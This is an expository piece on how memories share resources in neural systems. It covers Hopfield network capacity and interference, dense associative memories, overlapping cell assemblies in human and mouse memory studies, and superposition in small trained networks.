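Suppose the network starts in memory A, except that unit 1 is wrongly set to −1. Unit 1 has a weight of 0.25 from unit 2, weights of −0.25 from units 7 and 8, and zero weights from the rest. Unit 2 is +1 and units 7 and 8 are −1, so the input to unit 1 is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75, and unit 1 switches to +1. All the other units already match the signs of their inputs, so the network now holds memory A and stays there.

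To prove that such a process always stops, Hopfield defined an energy, E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ, where sᵢ is the current value of unit i and the sum runs over all i and j. When a unit switches, E decreases by the change in the unit's value multiplied by its input. This product is positive because a unit always switches towards the sign of its input, so E falls. In the example it falls from −1.5 to −3. The network has a finite number of states and cannot return to one with higher energy, so it ends in a state where no unit switches. Such a state is an attractor, and the starting states that lead to it form its basin of attraction. The proof requires the weight from i to j to equal the weight from j to i, but Hopfield's simulations usually settled even without this symmetry.

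The sharp switch between −1 and +1 lets the network recall one memory instead of a mixture. Hopfield compared his model with earlier linear networks, in which a cue that is 60 percent one stimulus and 40 percent another produces a mixture of the two responses in the same proportions. Given that cue, his network would, with high probability, produce only the first response.

He tested recall with five random patterns stored in 30 units. When he changed up to five units of a stored pattern, the network reached the nearest memory more than 90 percent of the time. From random starting states, about 85 percent of trials ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image, in which every unit has the opposite value. Another 10 percent ended in stable states with no obvious meaning.

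### Signal and interference

The input each unit receives when the network is in a memory determines whether that memory is stable. Suppose the network is in memory 1. Memory 1's contribution to the input of unit i is the sum of xᵢ(1)xⱼ(1)xⱼ(1)/N over the other N − 1 units. Since xⱼ(1) times itself is 1, the total is xᵢ(1) × (N − 1)/N, or nearly xᵢ(1). This signal, of size about 1, pushes the unit towards its correct value.

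Each of the other memories adds interference equal to its own value at unit i multiplied by roughly its cosine with memory 1. If the patterns are random, the total interference is the sum of (P − 1)(N − 1) products, each equally likely to be +1/N or −1/N. This sum has mean 0 and variance (P − 1)(N − 1)/N², or about (P − 1)/N. The unit switches to the wrong value only if the total interference opposes the signal and is larger than it.

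With five patterns in 100 units, the variance is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.2. An error requires interference of 5 standard deviations in the wrong direction, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 million. With 50 patterns, the standard deviation is 0.7, so 1.43 standard deviations are enough, and about 8 units in 100 go wrong at the first step.

The same calculation applies to damaged cues. If a fraction f of the units are wrong, the signal shrinks to about 1 − 2f while the interference stays much the same. With five patterns and 20 of the 100 units wrong, the signal is 0.6, which is still 3 standard deviations of the interference, so nearly every unit moves to its correct value. With 50 patterns, the first 8 errors reduce the signal from 1 to 0.84, which makes further errors more likely.

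All these memories use every unit and every connection, so they overlap completely in the resources they use. But two random patterns in 100 units typically have a cosine of only about 0.1, positive or negative. A few such overlaps do no harm, but enough of them together can outweigh the signal.

### How many memories fit

The capacity depends on how many errors one accepts, and the strictest criterion allows none. The probability that a unit goes wrong is roughly exp(−N/2P), ignoring smaller factors, and a memory has N units, so the expected number of errors stays small only if P is below about N/(2 ln N). *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory* (McEliece et al., 1987) proved that this is the limit for large networks if the network must recall most memories exactly. If it must recall every memory exactly, N × P units must be right, and the limit falls to N/(4 ln N). *Convergence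 Results in an Associative Memory Model* (Komlos and Paturi, 1988) proved that below this lower limit, every memory has a basin wide enough to correct a fixed fraction of wrong units, wherever the errors are.

*Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks* (Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky, 1985) allows a small fraction of errors in recall. It uses the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered magnets, to average over all possible random patterns. A network of N units has a stable state close to each memory for up to about 0.138N patterns. At that limit, about 1.5 percent of the units in each of these states are wrong, and the percentage drops very quickly with fewer patterns.

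Just above 0.138N patterns, these states vanish all at once. Amit and colleagues derived equations that show why. Wrong units tend to match other memories, which increases the interference and causes more errors. At the limit, this feedback raises the variance of the interference to about 1.5 times P/N. With any more patterns, the equations have no solution in which the errors level off near a memory.

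The two results are compatible, as Amit and colleagues pointed out. In a network of 10,000 units, an error rate of 1.5 percent leaves 150 units wrong, which is a small fraction but not exact recall. The replica method is not a full proof. According to *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns* (2026), other analyses have established lower bounds of 0.113N for the same kind of basin and 0.08N for a stricter kind.

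The LibreTexts textbook chapter gives a different figure, 0.18N, and credits it partly to McEliece and colleagues, although it is higher than either of their limits and higher than 0.138N. It is close to 0.185N, the number of patterns at which the probability that a unit goes wrong at the first step reaches 1 percent, according to *Memory Capacity*, lecture notes from the National University of Singapore.

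| Criterion | Limit | Patterns in 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Every memory comes back exactly | N/(4 ln N) | about 270 |
| Most memories come back exactly | N/(2 ln N) | about 540 |
| A stable state has about 1.5 percent of units wrong | 0.138N | 1,380 |
| 1 percent of units go wrong at the first step | 0.185N | 1,850 |

The first-step criterion excludes the errors that follow. At 0.138N the first-step error is only 0.36 percent, a quarter of the final error, and at 0.18N no stable state remains near the memories. The textbook's figure is therefore too high as a limit on distinct memories. Hopfield's estimate, about 0.15N, came from simulations of 30 and 100 units that took the values 0 and 1. He calculated that units with values +1 and −1 would store twice as many patterns at the same accuracy, so his figure isn't directly comparable with 0.138N.

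### Merged memories and mixtures

These limits assume random patterns, but real memories often resemble each other. Suppose memories A and B have a cosine of c. When the network is in A, a unit with the same value in both memories receives a signal of 1 + c, while a unit whose values differ receives only 1 − c because B pushes it toward the opposite value. The units that differ between similar memories are therefore the least stable.

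Hopfield tested this with eight patterns in 100 units. Seven were random, and the eighth differed from one of them in 30, 20 or 10 units. For units with values +1 and −1, the signals at the distinguishing units would be 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 respectively, while the other six memories would produce interference with a standard deviation of about 0.24. In the simulations, both similar memories were usually stable when they differed in 30 units. When they differed in 20, they usually had separate stable states, but these didn't quite match the stored patterns. When they differed in 10, they often fused into one. The memories shared every connection in all three cases, so the similarity of the patterns must explain the different results.

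A network can also settle into a mixture of memories that aren't similar at all. For three random patterns, one such mixture gives each unit the value it has in at least two of them. This majority state matches each pattern on about three quarters of the units, so its cosine with each is about 0.5. Each memory then pushes every unit towards the value it has in that memory, with a strength of about 0.5. The pushes add up to about 1.5 towards the majority value where all three memories agree, and about 0.5 where one disagrees, so the mixture is stable if there is little interference.

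Amit and colleagues found that such mixtures of three patterns are stable only when the network stores fewer than about 0.03N patterns. A network of 1,000 units storing 20 patterns has about 9,000 of these mixtures, counting mirror images, compared with 20 memories and their 20 mirror images. The mixtures are examples of what Hinton and colleagues called confabulations. Adding more memories removes the mixtures well before it removes the memories, because interference too weak to disrupt a signal of 1 can disrupt a signal of 0.5. Moderate interference therefore makes recall more discrete.

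At higher loads, a different kind of false state becomes important, one with no large overlap with any memory. Physicists call it a spin-glass state, after a type of disordered magnet. Above about 0.051N patterns, these states have lower energy than the memories. The memories remain stable up to 0.138N patterns because leaving one requires crossing an energy barrier that grows with the size of the network.

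State discreteness can therefore fail in more than one way. When two memories fuse, the network still settles into a definite state, but it is no longer possible to tell from that state which of the two the cue belonged to. Above the limit, the network also settles, but its final state is a poor indicator of the memory it started from.

The weights of a severely overloaded network can still hold information about which patterns were stored, even when the network can no longer recall any of them. Hopfield stored 500 patterns in 100 units and found that none of them was stable. He could still tell familiar patterns from unfamiliar ones most of the time by counting how many units switched soon after the start, since unfamiliar patterns caused faster switching.

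### Removing one memory

Since the weights are a sum, anyone who knows a pattern can remove it by subtracting its term. To remove memory B from the network of eight units, we subtract xᵢ(B)xⱼ(B)/8 from the weight between each pair of units i and j. The weight between units 1 and 2 falls from 0.25 to 0.125, and the weight between units 1 and 3 rises from 0 to 0.125. The resulting network is exactly the same as if B had never been stored.

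The memories are functionally discrete even though none has connections of its own. Removing one of P memories changes every weight but does not weaken the others, and the variance of the interference on them falls from (P − 1)/N to (P − 2)/N. The removed pattern is no longer an attractor, because when the network starts in it, each unit receives only interference. If a very similar memory remains, the old cue will probably retrieve it instead.

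The method also works on an overloaded network. If storing 50 patterns in 100 units has made recall impossible, subtracting 45 of them makes the other five stable again. This works because each memory's contribution remains in the sum even after the overload has destroyed the separate stable states. Adding a memory, unlike removing one, increases the interference for all the others, and the addition that takes the network over its limit makes them all impossible to recall.

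Subtracting a memory requires its exact pattern, which the weights alone do not provide. If one unit of a 100-unit pattern is wrong, the subtraction leaves 99 of the 4,950 connections with the wrong value. The weights must also still be a plain sum of the memories' terms. Hopfield studied a version with whole-number weights limited to the range −3 to +3, where any change that would take a weight outside that range has no effect. This network avoids overload by gradually forgetting its oldest memories, but subtracting a memory's term can remove a contribution that a weight never received.

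Training by error correction creates a deeper problem. Jagota and Mandziuk (1998) compared Hopfield's storage rule with one in which the network sees each pattern many times. Under this kind of rule, a pattern changes a unit's weights only when the unit gets that pattern wrong, so how much each pattern adds depends on which errors the other patterns have caused or corrected. Even with a complete record of the changes made for one pattern, subtracting them would not give the same network as training on only the other patterns.

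Removing a single proposition is even harder in a network with hidden units trained by backpropagation, such as Network A. The adjustment for one proposition depends on the current hidden activity, which earlier adjustments for every other proposition have shaped. The weights therefore contain no fixed term for "Dogs have fur", and one has to search for a change that removes only this proposition, whereas Hopfield's rule gives that change in advance.

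The Hopfield network therefore shows that memories stored across all the same weights can sometimes be gained or lost one by one. It is weaker evidence about human beliefs, because its memories are arbitrary patterns with no logical structure, it cannot infer one memory from others, and its learning rule assumes that each connection keeps an exact running total. Experiments on the brain are needed to determine how far biological memories overlap.

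### Dense associative memories

Hopfield's rule fails at high loads because many small overlaps add up. Dense associative memories, which Krotov and Hopfield introduced in 2016, reduce the influence of small overlaps. The original network's energy depends on the square of each memory's dot product with the current state. The new models replace the square with a function F that rises more steeply, so a good match counts for far more than many poor ones.

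Suppose F(x) = xⁿ. When the network's state matches a stored memory, its dot product with that memory is N, and its dot products with other random memories are typically about √N. The signal at a unit is then proportional to Nⁿ⁻¹, while P other memories produce interference of about √P × √(Nⁿ⁻¹). Signal and interference stay in proportion if P grows as Nⁿ⁻¹, which is N for the original network (n = 2) and N² for n = 3. *Dynamical Properties of Dense Associative Memory* (2025) calculated the constants with an approximate theory. For n = 3, the limit is about 0.084N², or 840 patterns in 100 units, compared with 14 for the original rule. The basins remain large when n is large.

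Much of this gain comes from having more coefficients in which to store memories. The original network has one coefficient for each pair of units, while a cubic energy has one for each group of three. 100 units form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. At the capacity limit, the original network stores about 0.28 bits per pair and the cubic one about 0.5 bits per group of three. In both networks, all the memories share one set of coefficients.

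Demircigil and colleagues (2017) showed in *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity* that the number of memories can grow exponentially with the number of units if F is an exponential function. The tutorial *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) explains that capacity rises as the energy becomes more sharply peaked around the memories, and that the basins of attraction remain large in the exponential case.

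Keeping memories discrete limits how many any associative memory can store, because their basins cannot overlap. *The Capacity of the Kanerva Associative Memory is Exponential* (Chou, 1987) derives this limit from the number of basins of a given size that can fit among the 2ᴺ possible states. The limit falls as each memory is required to correct more errors. If each must correct errors in 10 percent of the units, the number of memories can grow no faster than about 2 to the power 0.53N. If each must correct 25 percent, the exponent falls to 0.19N, which gives a limit of roughly 500,000 memories for 100 units.

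These newer models can still work when the stored patterns are similar. *Exponential Capacity in Multilayer Hetero-Associative Neural Networks* (2026) studied networks that recall one pattern from another, and compared the theory with structured data in which patterns were correlated and several cues led to the same answer. The exponential capacity and the predicted basins still held, but large storage capacity did not guarantee strong generalization.

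A network can also reach high capacity if its memories don't share weights. A function such as an exponential is hard to build from ordinary connections between pairs of neurons, so in 2021 Krotov and Hopfield proposed a circuit with additional hidden neurons. In its simplest form, each memory has its own hidden neuron, whose connection weights copy the memory's pattern. The memories still share the visible neurons, but deleting one hidden neuron removes one memory.

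*A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) presents a circuit with ordinary connections in which the number of memories grows exponentially with the number of hidden neurons. Since there are far more memories than hidden neurons, the memories must share them. If the number of visible neurons is fixed, the number of weights grows only in proportion to the number of hidden neurons. Weights of limited precision therefore cannot specify exponentially many unrelated patterns, so at that scale the stored patterns must have some structure in common.

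## Memories that share cells in the hippocampus

Every memory in a Hopfield network uses all the units. In the hippocampus, a structure in the temporal lobe that people need for remembering events, a memory seems to use a small group of cells, and two groups may share some cells. Researchers have measured this overlap in people by recording from the hippocampus and the regions around it, together called the medial temporal lobe. In a mouse experiment, researchers silenced shared cells in the amygdala, a neighbouring region involved in fear.

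### Cells that respond to a concept

When drugs fail to control a patient's epilepsy, surgeons may implant electrodes for a week or more to find where the seizures start. Fine wires at the electrode tips can record single neurons, some of which respond to one person or place in almost any form. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) describes how one such neuron may fire at different photographs of Jennifer Aniston and also at her written or spoken name. These neurons are called concept cells, and all the cells that respond to a concept form its assembly.

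De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016), in *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web*, studied neurons that respond to more than one concept. They showed patients about 100 pictures of familiar people and places, six times each. A neuron counted as responding to a picture if it typically fired at least twice between 0.2 and 1 second after the picture appeared, if this exceeded its average before the picture by five standard deviations, and if it passed a statistical test. To measure how closely two concepts were associated, they counted web pages that mentioned both and adjusted for how often each appeared alone. These scores correlated with the patients' own ratings.

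Across 49 patients, 261 recorded units responded to more than one picture, and the pictures that shared a unit were more closely associated than other pairs. One hippocampal neuron responded to three of a patient's relatives and to two celebrities whom the patient associated with one of those relatives, but not to another relative. The link between association and shared units also held within categories such as actors, and visual similarity explained the sharing less well than association did. The neurons responded after 253 milliseconds on average, compared with 409 milliseconds in an earlier study in which people recalled a picture from a cue, which suggests that they were not responding because one picture had reminded the patient of another.

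The interpretation is still disputed. Other researchers have proposed that some of these neurons respond to visual features that the pictures share. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the study behind this proposal showed each picture only once and used a weak criterion for a response, so many of the responses it reported could be false positives. Quian Quiroga also co-wrote the 2016 study, so he is defending his own findings.

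De Falco and colleagues estimated that a neuron responding to one picture of a closely associated pair had about a 4 percent chance of responding to the other, compared with 1 percent or less for unrelated pairs. For each unit, they divided the number of pairs in which it responded to both pictures by the number in which it responded to only one, then averaged the results over 550 units. This ratio can understate the share of cells that two assemblies have in common. If two assemblies of 100 cells share 7, then 186 cells respond to only one concept, and 7/186 is just under 4 percent. The true overlap could therefore be nearer 7 percent, though the averaging rules out an exact conversion. The estimate could also be too high, because 290 of the units were multi-units, which mix signals from neurons that the analysis could not separate, so two neighbouring cells with different concepts can look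 like one shared cell.

Even a few percent overlap is far above chance. By one estimate, each concept uses about 0.23 percent of the neurons in the medial temporal lobe, so two unrelated assemblies would share about 0.23 percent of their cells. Overlap may also change with time. An earlier experiment by the same group found that about 40 percent of neurons encoded associations the patients had just learned, and De Falco and colleagues suggest that only a small fraction of such neurons continue to encode them for long.

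### The overlap at which two memories merge

De Falco and Quian Quiroga then joined a team of theorists to work out what such overlaps would do in an attractor network, which settles into stored states as Hopfield's does. The resulting model, which Gastaldi, Schwalger and colleagues (2021) describe in *When shared concept cells support associations*, gives each neuron a firing rate between 0 and 40 spikes per second. Each memory is a random 0.2 percent of the neurons, or about 20 cells in a simulation of 10,000. The weight between neurons i and j is

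wᵢⱼ = A/[Nγ(1 − γ)] × Σ (ξᵢ − γ)(ξⱼ − γ)

where the sum runs over all the memories, ξᵢ is 1 if neuron i belongs to the memory and 0 if it does not, γ is 0.002, N is the number of neurons and A sets the overall strength of the connections. This is Hopfield's rule adapted to memories that use few cells. The overlap c is the fraction of one memory's cells that also belong to the other.

Suppose memory 1 is fully active, memory 2 receives no stimulus, and the two share a fraction c of their cells. If a fully active memory gives each of its own cells an input of 1, a cell that belongs only to memory 2 receives about c, because the shared cells are already firing. The model's neurons have a threshold of 0.25 on this scale. At an overlap of 5 percent, the cell receives only 0.05 and does not fire, but it now needs about 0.2 from outside to start firing instead of 0.25, so recalling one memory makes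 the other easier to recall.

As the overlap approaches 25 percent, the shared cells bring the rest of memory 2's cells to their threshold without outside input. Those cells then excite one another until the whole memory is active. Because cells fire a little even below the threshold, the limit in the model is lower, at 22 percent. Above that limit, a cue for either memory always recalls both, so the two memories can no longer be read separately. The network's states are still discrete, since it can still either rest or settle into a definite active state.

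The limit depended little on the number of other stored memories or on whether two, three or four memories overlapped. It depended much more on the neurons' response curve. For very large networks with a sharp threshold h₀ on the same scale, the limit is γ + (1 − γ)h₀, which is almost h₀. With response curves measured in a visual area of the macaque brain, Gastaldi and colleagues obtained a limit of 34 percent. They had no measurements of the necessary parameters for the human hippocampus, so the 22 percent limit applies to their chosen model and is not an estimate for people. The human overlaps are well below both figures.

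Association may also require a minimum overlap. In the basic model, two unrelated memories can be active together even if they share no more cells than chance predicts. The theorists therefore added inhibition that grows with the network's total activity, as it would with inhibitory neurons, and used a lower threshold and a steeper response curve. These changes prevented unrelated memories from being active together. With overlaps above 5 percent, the network could recall either memory alone or both at once, and at 50 percent the two merged.

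If the inhibition rises and falls rhythmically and neurons become harder to excite after firing, the network moves from one memory to another that shares cells with it. In simulations, the network produced such chains with an overlap of 20 percent but not with chance overlap. Gastaldi and colleagues concluded that the 4 to 5 percent overlap found in people could support chains for some choices of parameters. *Formation and retrieval of cell assemblies*, which presents a more detailed model of the mouse hippocampus, uses an overlap of 5 percent partly because of their result, so it is not an independent test of that figure.

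An assembly can share cells with several others without making recall ambiguous. Suppose you met a friend with Anna in Barcelona and with Ben in Pisa, so that the friend's assembly overlaps with Anna's and Ben's. In the simulation, Anna's and Ben's assemblies both received weak stimulation while the friend's was active. Activating the Barcelona assembly, which overlapped with the friend's and Anna's, brought up Anna, and activating the Pisa assembly brought up Ben. The friend's own cells do not have to change with the context, which is consistent with *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, a study of neurons in patients as they learned and recalled stories set in different contexts.

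### Silencing the shared cells

To find out what shared cells do, researchers have to change the cells' activity, which they can do in mice. A burst of activity switches on certain genes in a neuron, including *c-fos* and *Arc*. By attaching the DNA that controls such a gene to an introduced gene, researchers can make active neurons produce a chosen protein, such as one that lets light silence the cell. In many experiments, researchers give the mice doxycycline, a drug that prevents this labelling, and withdraw it for a chosen period so that only cells active during that period are labelled.

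In *Overlapping memory trace indispensable for linking, but not recalling, individual memories*, Yokose, Okubo-Suzuki and colleagues (2017) gave mice two unpleasant memories. The mice learned to avoid a saccharin solution after it was followed by injections of lithium chloride, which makes them ill. Days later, they learned to freeze at a tone that came with electric shocks. Over three sessions, the researchers then linked the memories by sounding the tone whenever the mice licked saccharin. Afterwards, saccharin alone made the mice freeze, although it had never come with a shock. Control mice, which had received only saccharin in these sessions, froze less.

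To measure the overlap, the researchers tested the two memories about half an hour apart and then examined the amygdala. They identified the cells active in each test by the products of two different genes in the cell nuclei. In the linked mice, 15.2 percent of the cells active in either test were active in both, compared with 9.1 percent in the controls.

These percentages are not comparable with the human ones. The model defines overlap as a fraction of each memory's own cells. By that measure, 15.2 percent becomes about 20 percent of the larger group and 37 percent of the smaller. Even in the controls, the shared cells made up about a quarter of the smaller group. But Abatis, Perin and colleagues (2024), in *Fear learning induces synaptic potentiation between engram neurons*, put the share of lateral amygdala neurons that a fear memory recruits at 10 to 30 percent. Two independent memories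 of that size would share 10 to 30 percent of their cells by chance. The model's limit of 22 percent does not apply here, because it assumes memories that use a hundredth as many cells.

Yokose and colleagues first silenced the cells of the tone memory during the linking sessions. This reduced the later overlap between the two memories' cells and the freezing in response to saccharin, while both original memories remained. This result showed that joint activity helps to create the link, but it did not show that the shared cells are needed once the link exists.

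They therefore built a label that marked only cells active on two occasions. Cells active in a test with the tone made an enzyme that unlocked another gene. If these cells were active again in a saccharin test a day later, the unlocked gene produced the light-sensitive protein. In the next saccharin test, the researchers silenced the labelled cells in 13 mice but not in 12 others. The mice with silenced cells froze less in response to saccharin but avoided drinking it as much as before, and the freezing returned in a later test without light. In other mice, silencing the same kind of cells during the tone test did not noticeably reduce freezing (eight mice with silencing, seven without).

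The link was therefore functionally discrete from the two memories, because it could be switched off and on again while both memories still worked. The shared cells may nevertheless have contributed to both. An attractor network can complete a memory from a part of it, so the cells that belong to only one memory might be enough to recall it without the shared cells. By contrast, when Yokose and colleagues silenced the whole group of cells labelled during tone training, the mice froze less at the tone. The review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* describes a similar result in part of the hippocampus for fear of a place.

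Imperfect labelling makes the result harder to interpret. The label marked 13.5 percent of cells in the linked mice, but it also marked 4.2 percent in mice that skipped the saccharin test, where it should have marked almost none. So some of the silenced cells were probably not shared. Since recall survived, these extra cells matter less than any shared cells the label missed, which could have kept both memories working. The tone comparison also used too few mice to rule out a modest loss. And if freezing at saccharin depends on a weaker signal than freezing at the tone, a slight general loss of activity could have reduced only the freezing at saccharin.

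### Losing one memory and keeping the other

Functional discreteness also requires that one memory can be lost while the other stays, and another of the group's experiments gave less support for this. Immediately after a saccharin test, they injected the amygdala with anisomycin, a drug that blocks protein production and can disrupt a memory that has just been recalled. In mice that had linked the saccharin and tone memories, the drug weakened both, even though the tone had not sounded. In mice that had not linked them, it weakened only the saccharin memory.

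*Synapse-specific representation of the identity of overlapping memory engrams* (2018) reports the opposite for two linked fear memories. Completely erasing one did not affect the other, even though they shared cells. Strengthening or weakening the synapses (connections between neurons) specific to one memory changed the recall of only that memory. A cell can take part in both memories through different synapses.

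The conflict may have arisen because saccharin also brought back the tone memory in the linked mice, which did freeze at saccharin. Anisomycin would then have reached both memories while they were active and vulnerable. If so, linked memories are hard to recall separately but could still be stored separately. Testing this would require giving the drug while the shared cells were silent.

Synapses are not wholly independent of one another either, because dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive their inputs, combine their signals. *Compartmentalized dendritic plasticity in the mouse retrosplenial cortex links contextual memories* found that linked memories tended to activate the same segments of dendrite and to add new clusters of synapses there, whereas independent memories did not. Reactivating the dendrites used for one memory was enough to link another to it. Memories that have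 separate synapses may thus still share a dendrite.

### Overlap in the mouse hippocampus

Mice also link memories formed within a few hours of each other. According to *Memory engram stability and flexibility*, this happens because neurons that were easily excited during one experience are still easily excited during the next, so they help store both memories. When the experiences are a week apart, the two memories normally share fewer cells.

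*The prefrontal cortex controls memory organization in the hippocampus* (De Sousa, Zeidler and colleagues, 2026) found that the brain actively maintains this separation. Mice explored cage A and, seven days later, cage B. Two days later they received a shock in B, and the researchers then measured how much they froze in A. Normally the mice froze little there. When the researchers had inhibited part of the prefrontal cortex while the mice explored B, the mice froze in A about as much as in B. They froze less in an unfamiliar cage, so they had not become afraid of every cage.

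The inhibition also increased the overlap between the cells active in A and B in the hippocampal region CA1, but not in CA3, the region that Gastaldi and colleagues mainly had in mind for their attractor network. This suggests that linking can involve a region whose circuitry the model was not built to describe. It does not refute the model, which describes the effects of overlap once it exists. De Sousa and colleagues changed the overlap indirectly and did not silence the shared cells, so their experiment supports the connection between overlap and linking but does not repeat the test in the amygdala.

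Freezing is also a coarse measure of memory. A mouse that freezes in both A and B may have confused the cages, or it may know which cage it is in and have learned to associate A with B. A person's answers in a memory test can be coarse too. In the preprint *Cellular code for mnemonic pattern separation in the human hippocampus*, Kurilenko, Mosher and colleagues (2026) report recordings of 3,506 neurons in 97 patients, who sometimes mistook a new picture for a similar one they had seen. Some neurons responded differently to these pictures than to familiar ones that the patients recognized correctly, even though the patients gave the same answer to both.

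## More features than dimensions in small trained networks

A Hopfield network recalls one memory at a time, and the mouse experiments involved only two memories. Brains and networks usually have to represent more than that at once, such as a scene with several objects, each with its own colour and shape. When representations that share units are active together, their activities add up, and it may be impossible to tell from the total which contents produced it. Small artificial networks are useful for studying this problem because researchers choose the features and can check every read-out against the true values.

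### Sums that hide their parts

Smolensky's strings showed that different combinations of patterns can have the same sum. This can happen with only four units. The patterns 1100 and 0011 add up to 1111, as do 1010 and 0101, so the pair cannot be identified from the sum alone.

*How Lateral Connections and Spiking Dynamics May Separate Multiple Objects Moving Together* describes the superposition catastrophe in models of the visual system. When the neurons for two objects are active at the same time, these models can wrongly join a feature of one object to a feature of the other. Learning that strengthens connections whenever two neurons are active together makes the problem worse, because it links both objects to the same output neurons, which then respond to the combination.

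Longer patterns make such coincidences rare. Suppose each item has a random pattern of +1s and −1s. Two pairs of items have the same sum only if their sums match at every unit, and the chance of a match at any one unit is 3/8. The sums coincide about 2 percent of the time with four units and about 3 times in a billion with 20.

Even when the sums differ, a network needs a practical way to read them. In *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017) calculated how often a simple read-out succeeds. Their network stores a sequence of k tokens, such as letters, in the activity of m units. Each of the n possible tokens has a random code. In one version, the network shuffles its current sum across the units in the same way at every step, then adds the next token's code. The number of times a token's code has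 been shuffled records its place in the sequence. To read the token from three steps ago, the network reverses three shuffles, takes the dot product of the result with each of the n codes, and picks the token with the largest value.

As in the Hopfield network, many small random overlaps interfere with the signal, but here the tokens share activity rather than weights. The signal is about √(m/k) times as large as the typical interference.

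The probability of misreading a token is at most roughly ½(n − 1)e^(−m/4k). For 26 letters and a space, this guarantees 99 percent accuracy with about 29 units per stored token, so 1,000 units can hold about 35 letters. The exact formula that Frady and colleagues derived gives lower error rates, about 0.2 percent for 35 letters and 6 percent for 70. The required number of units grows with the logarithm of n, so a thousand times as many possible tokens requires only about twice as many units.

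Sums are therefore readable when few items are active, even if a great many could be active. The formula assumes that the codes are random and independent, and it holds for several published coding schemes that meet this condition. Frady and colleagues found that the sum carries the most information, about half a bit per unit, at loads where many individual tokens are decoded incorrectly. They also trained the codes and the read-out of a 1,000-unit network, but training did not improve on random codes.

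### A network that chooses what to share

In the sequence network, every token matters equally and the read-out only has to pick the highest-scoring token. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied a network whose task is to reproduce the strength of every feature, though it can leave some out.

Its input x is a list of n feature strengths. Each strength is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The features switch on independently. The network first compresses the input to m numbers, with m smaller than n:

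h = Wx

Each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature, and h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The network then tries to rebuild the input:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The transpose Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with every feature direction, so this is a tied read-out. The bias b adds a learned constant to each result. The ReLU, or rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the loss

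L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the sum runs over all features and all inputs, and Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network can drop a feature by shrinking its direction to length zero.

Elhage and colleagues first trained networks to represent five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the networks gave the two most important features orthogonal directions and dropped the other three. At 80 percent sparsity, they kept four features in two antipodal pairs, with the directions in each pair pointing opposite ways. At 90 percent, they kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

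Without the ReLU, a network keeps only the m most important features, however sparse they are. Its loss is approximately

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first term falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. In a linear network, an extra feature never reduces the first term by more than it adds to the second.

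### What the ReLU and the bias remove

The ReLU reduces the error caused by overlap. For example, two features can share one dimension if feature 1 has the direction +1 and feature 2 has the direction −1, so that h = x₁ − x₂. If only feature 2 is active, with strength 0.6, then h is −0.6. The read-out for feature 2 is 0.6, which is correct. The read-out for feature 1 is −0.6, which the ReLU turns into the correct value, 0. But if both features are active with strength 0.6, they cancel, and the network's output is the same as if neither were active.

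Sharing is worthwhile if such collisions are rare enough. Suppose each feature is either fully on, with probability p, or off. An antipodal pair then fails only when both features are on, so its expected loss is (I₁ + I₂)p². If the network stores feature 1 and treats feature 2 as always off, the expected loss is I₂p. Sharing has the lower expected loss when p is below I₂/(I₁ + I₂). For equally important features, this threshold is one half, as Shi and colleagues also calculate. If feature 2 is a tenth as important as feature 1, the threshold is about 9 percent.

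Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern by training ten networks at each of many combinations of sparsity and importance. As they varied these settings, the best solution switched abruptly between ignoring the extra feature, sharing the dimension, and giving the dimension to the extra feature alone.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) extends the argument to wider networks by starting with m features in orthogonal directions and adding one more, opposite to one of them. The benefit is proportional to the probability that the new feature is active, and the harm is proportional to the much smaller probability that both features in the pair are active together. For independent, rarely active features, a network with no superposition is therefore never optimal.

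The ReLU cannot remove positive interference, which occurs in the pentagon. Each feature there has a cosine of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. When one feature is active at full strength, the ReLU removes the two negative errors but leaves 0.31 in each neighbour's read-out.

A bias of −0.31 would remove these errors too, but it would also reduce the active feature's own read-out to 0.69. Longer directions can make up for this. If their squared length is 1.45 and the bias is −0.45, a feature at full strength gives exactly 1 and its neighbours give 0, but a feature at half strength gives only 0.28. The pentagons that Elhage and colleagues trained had a slight negative bias and slightly longer directions, a compromise between false alarms and underestimates. The bias can also set the output for a feature that the network drops to that feature's average value.

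### Fractions of a dimension

To measure how much of a dimension each feature has to itself, Elhage and colleagues defined feature dimensionality:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is the direction of feature i scaled to length 1, and the sum is over all features, including i. If all the directions have length 1, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 1 plus the sum of the squared cosines between feature i's direction and each of the others.

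A feature orthogonal to all the others has a dimensionality of 1. In an antipodal pair, the cosine is −1, so the dimensionality is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a triangle, each feature has a cosine of −1/2 with the other two, which gives 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. In a pentagon, the squared cosines are about 0.095 for each of the two neighbours and 0.655 for each of the other two features. These four values add up to 1.5, so the dimensionality is 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5.

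| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated direction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

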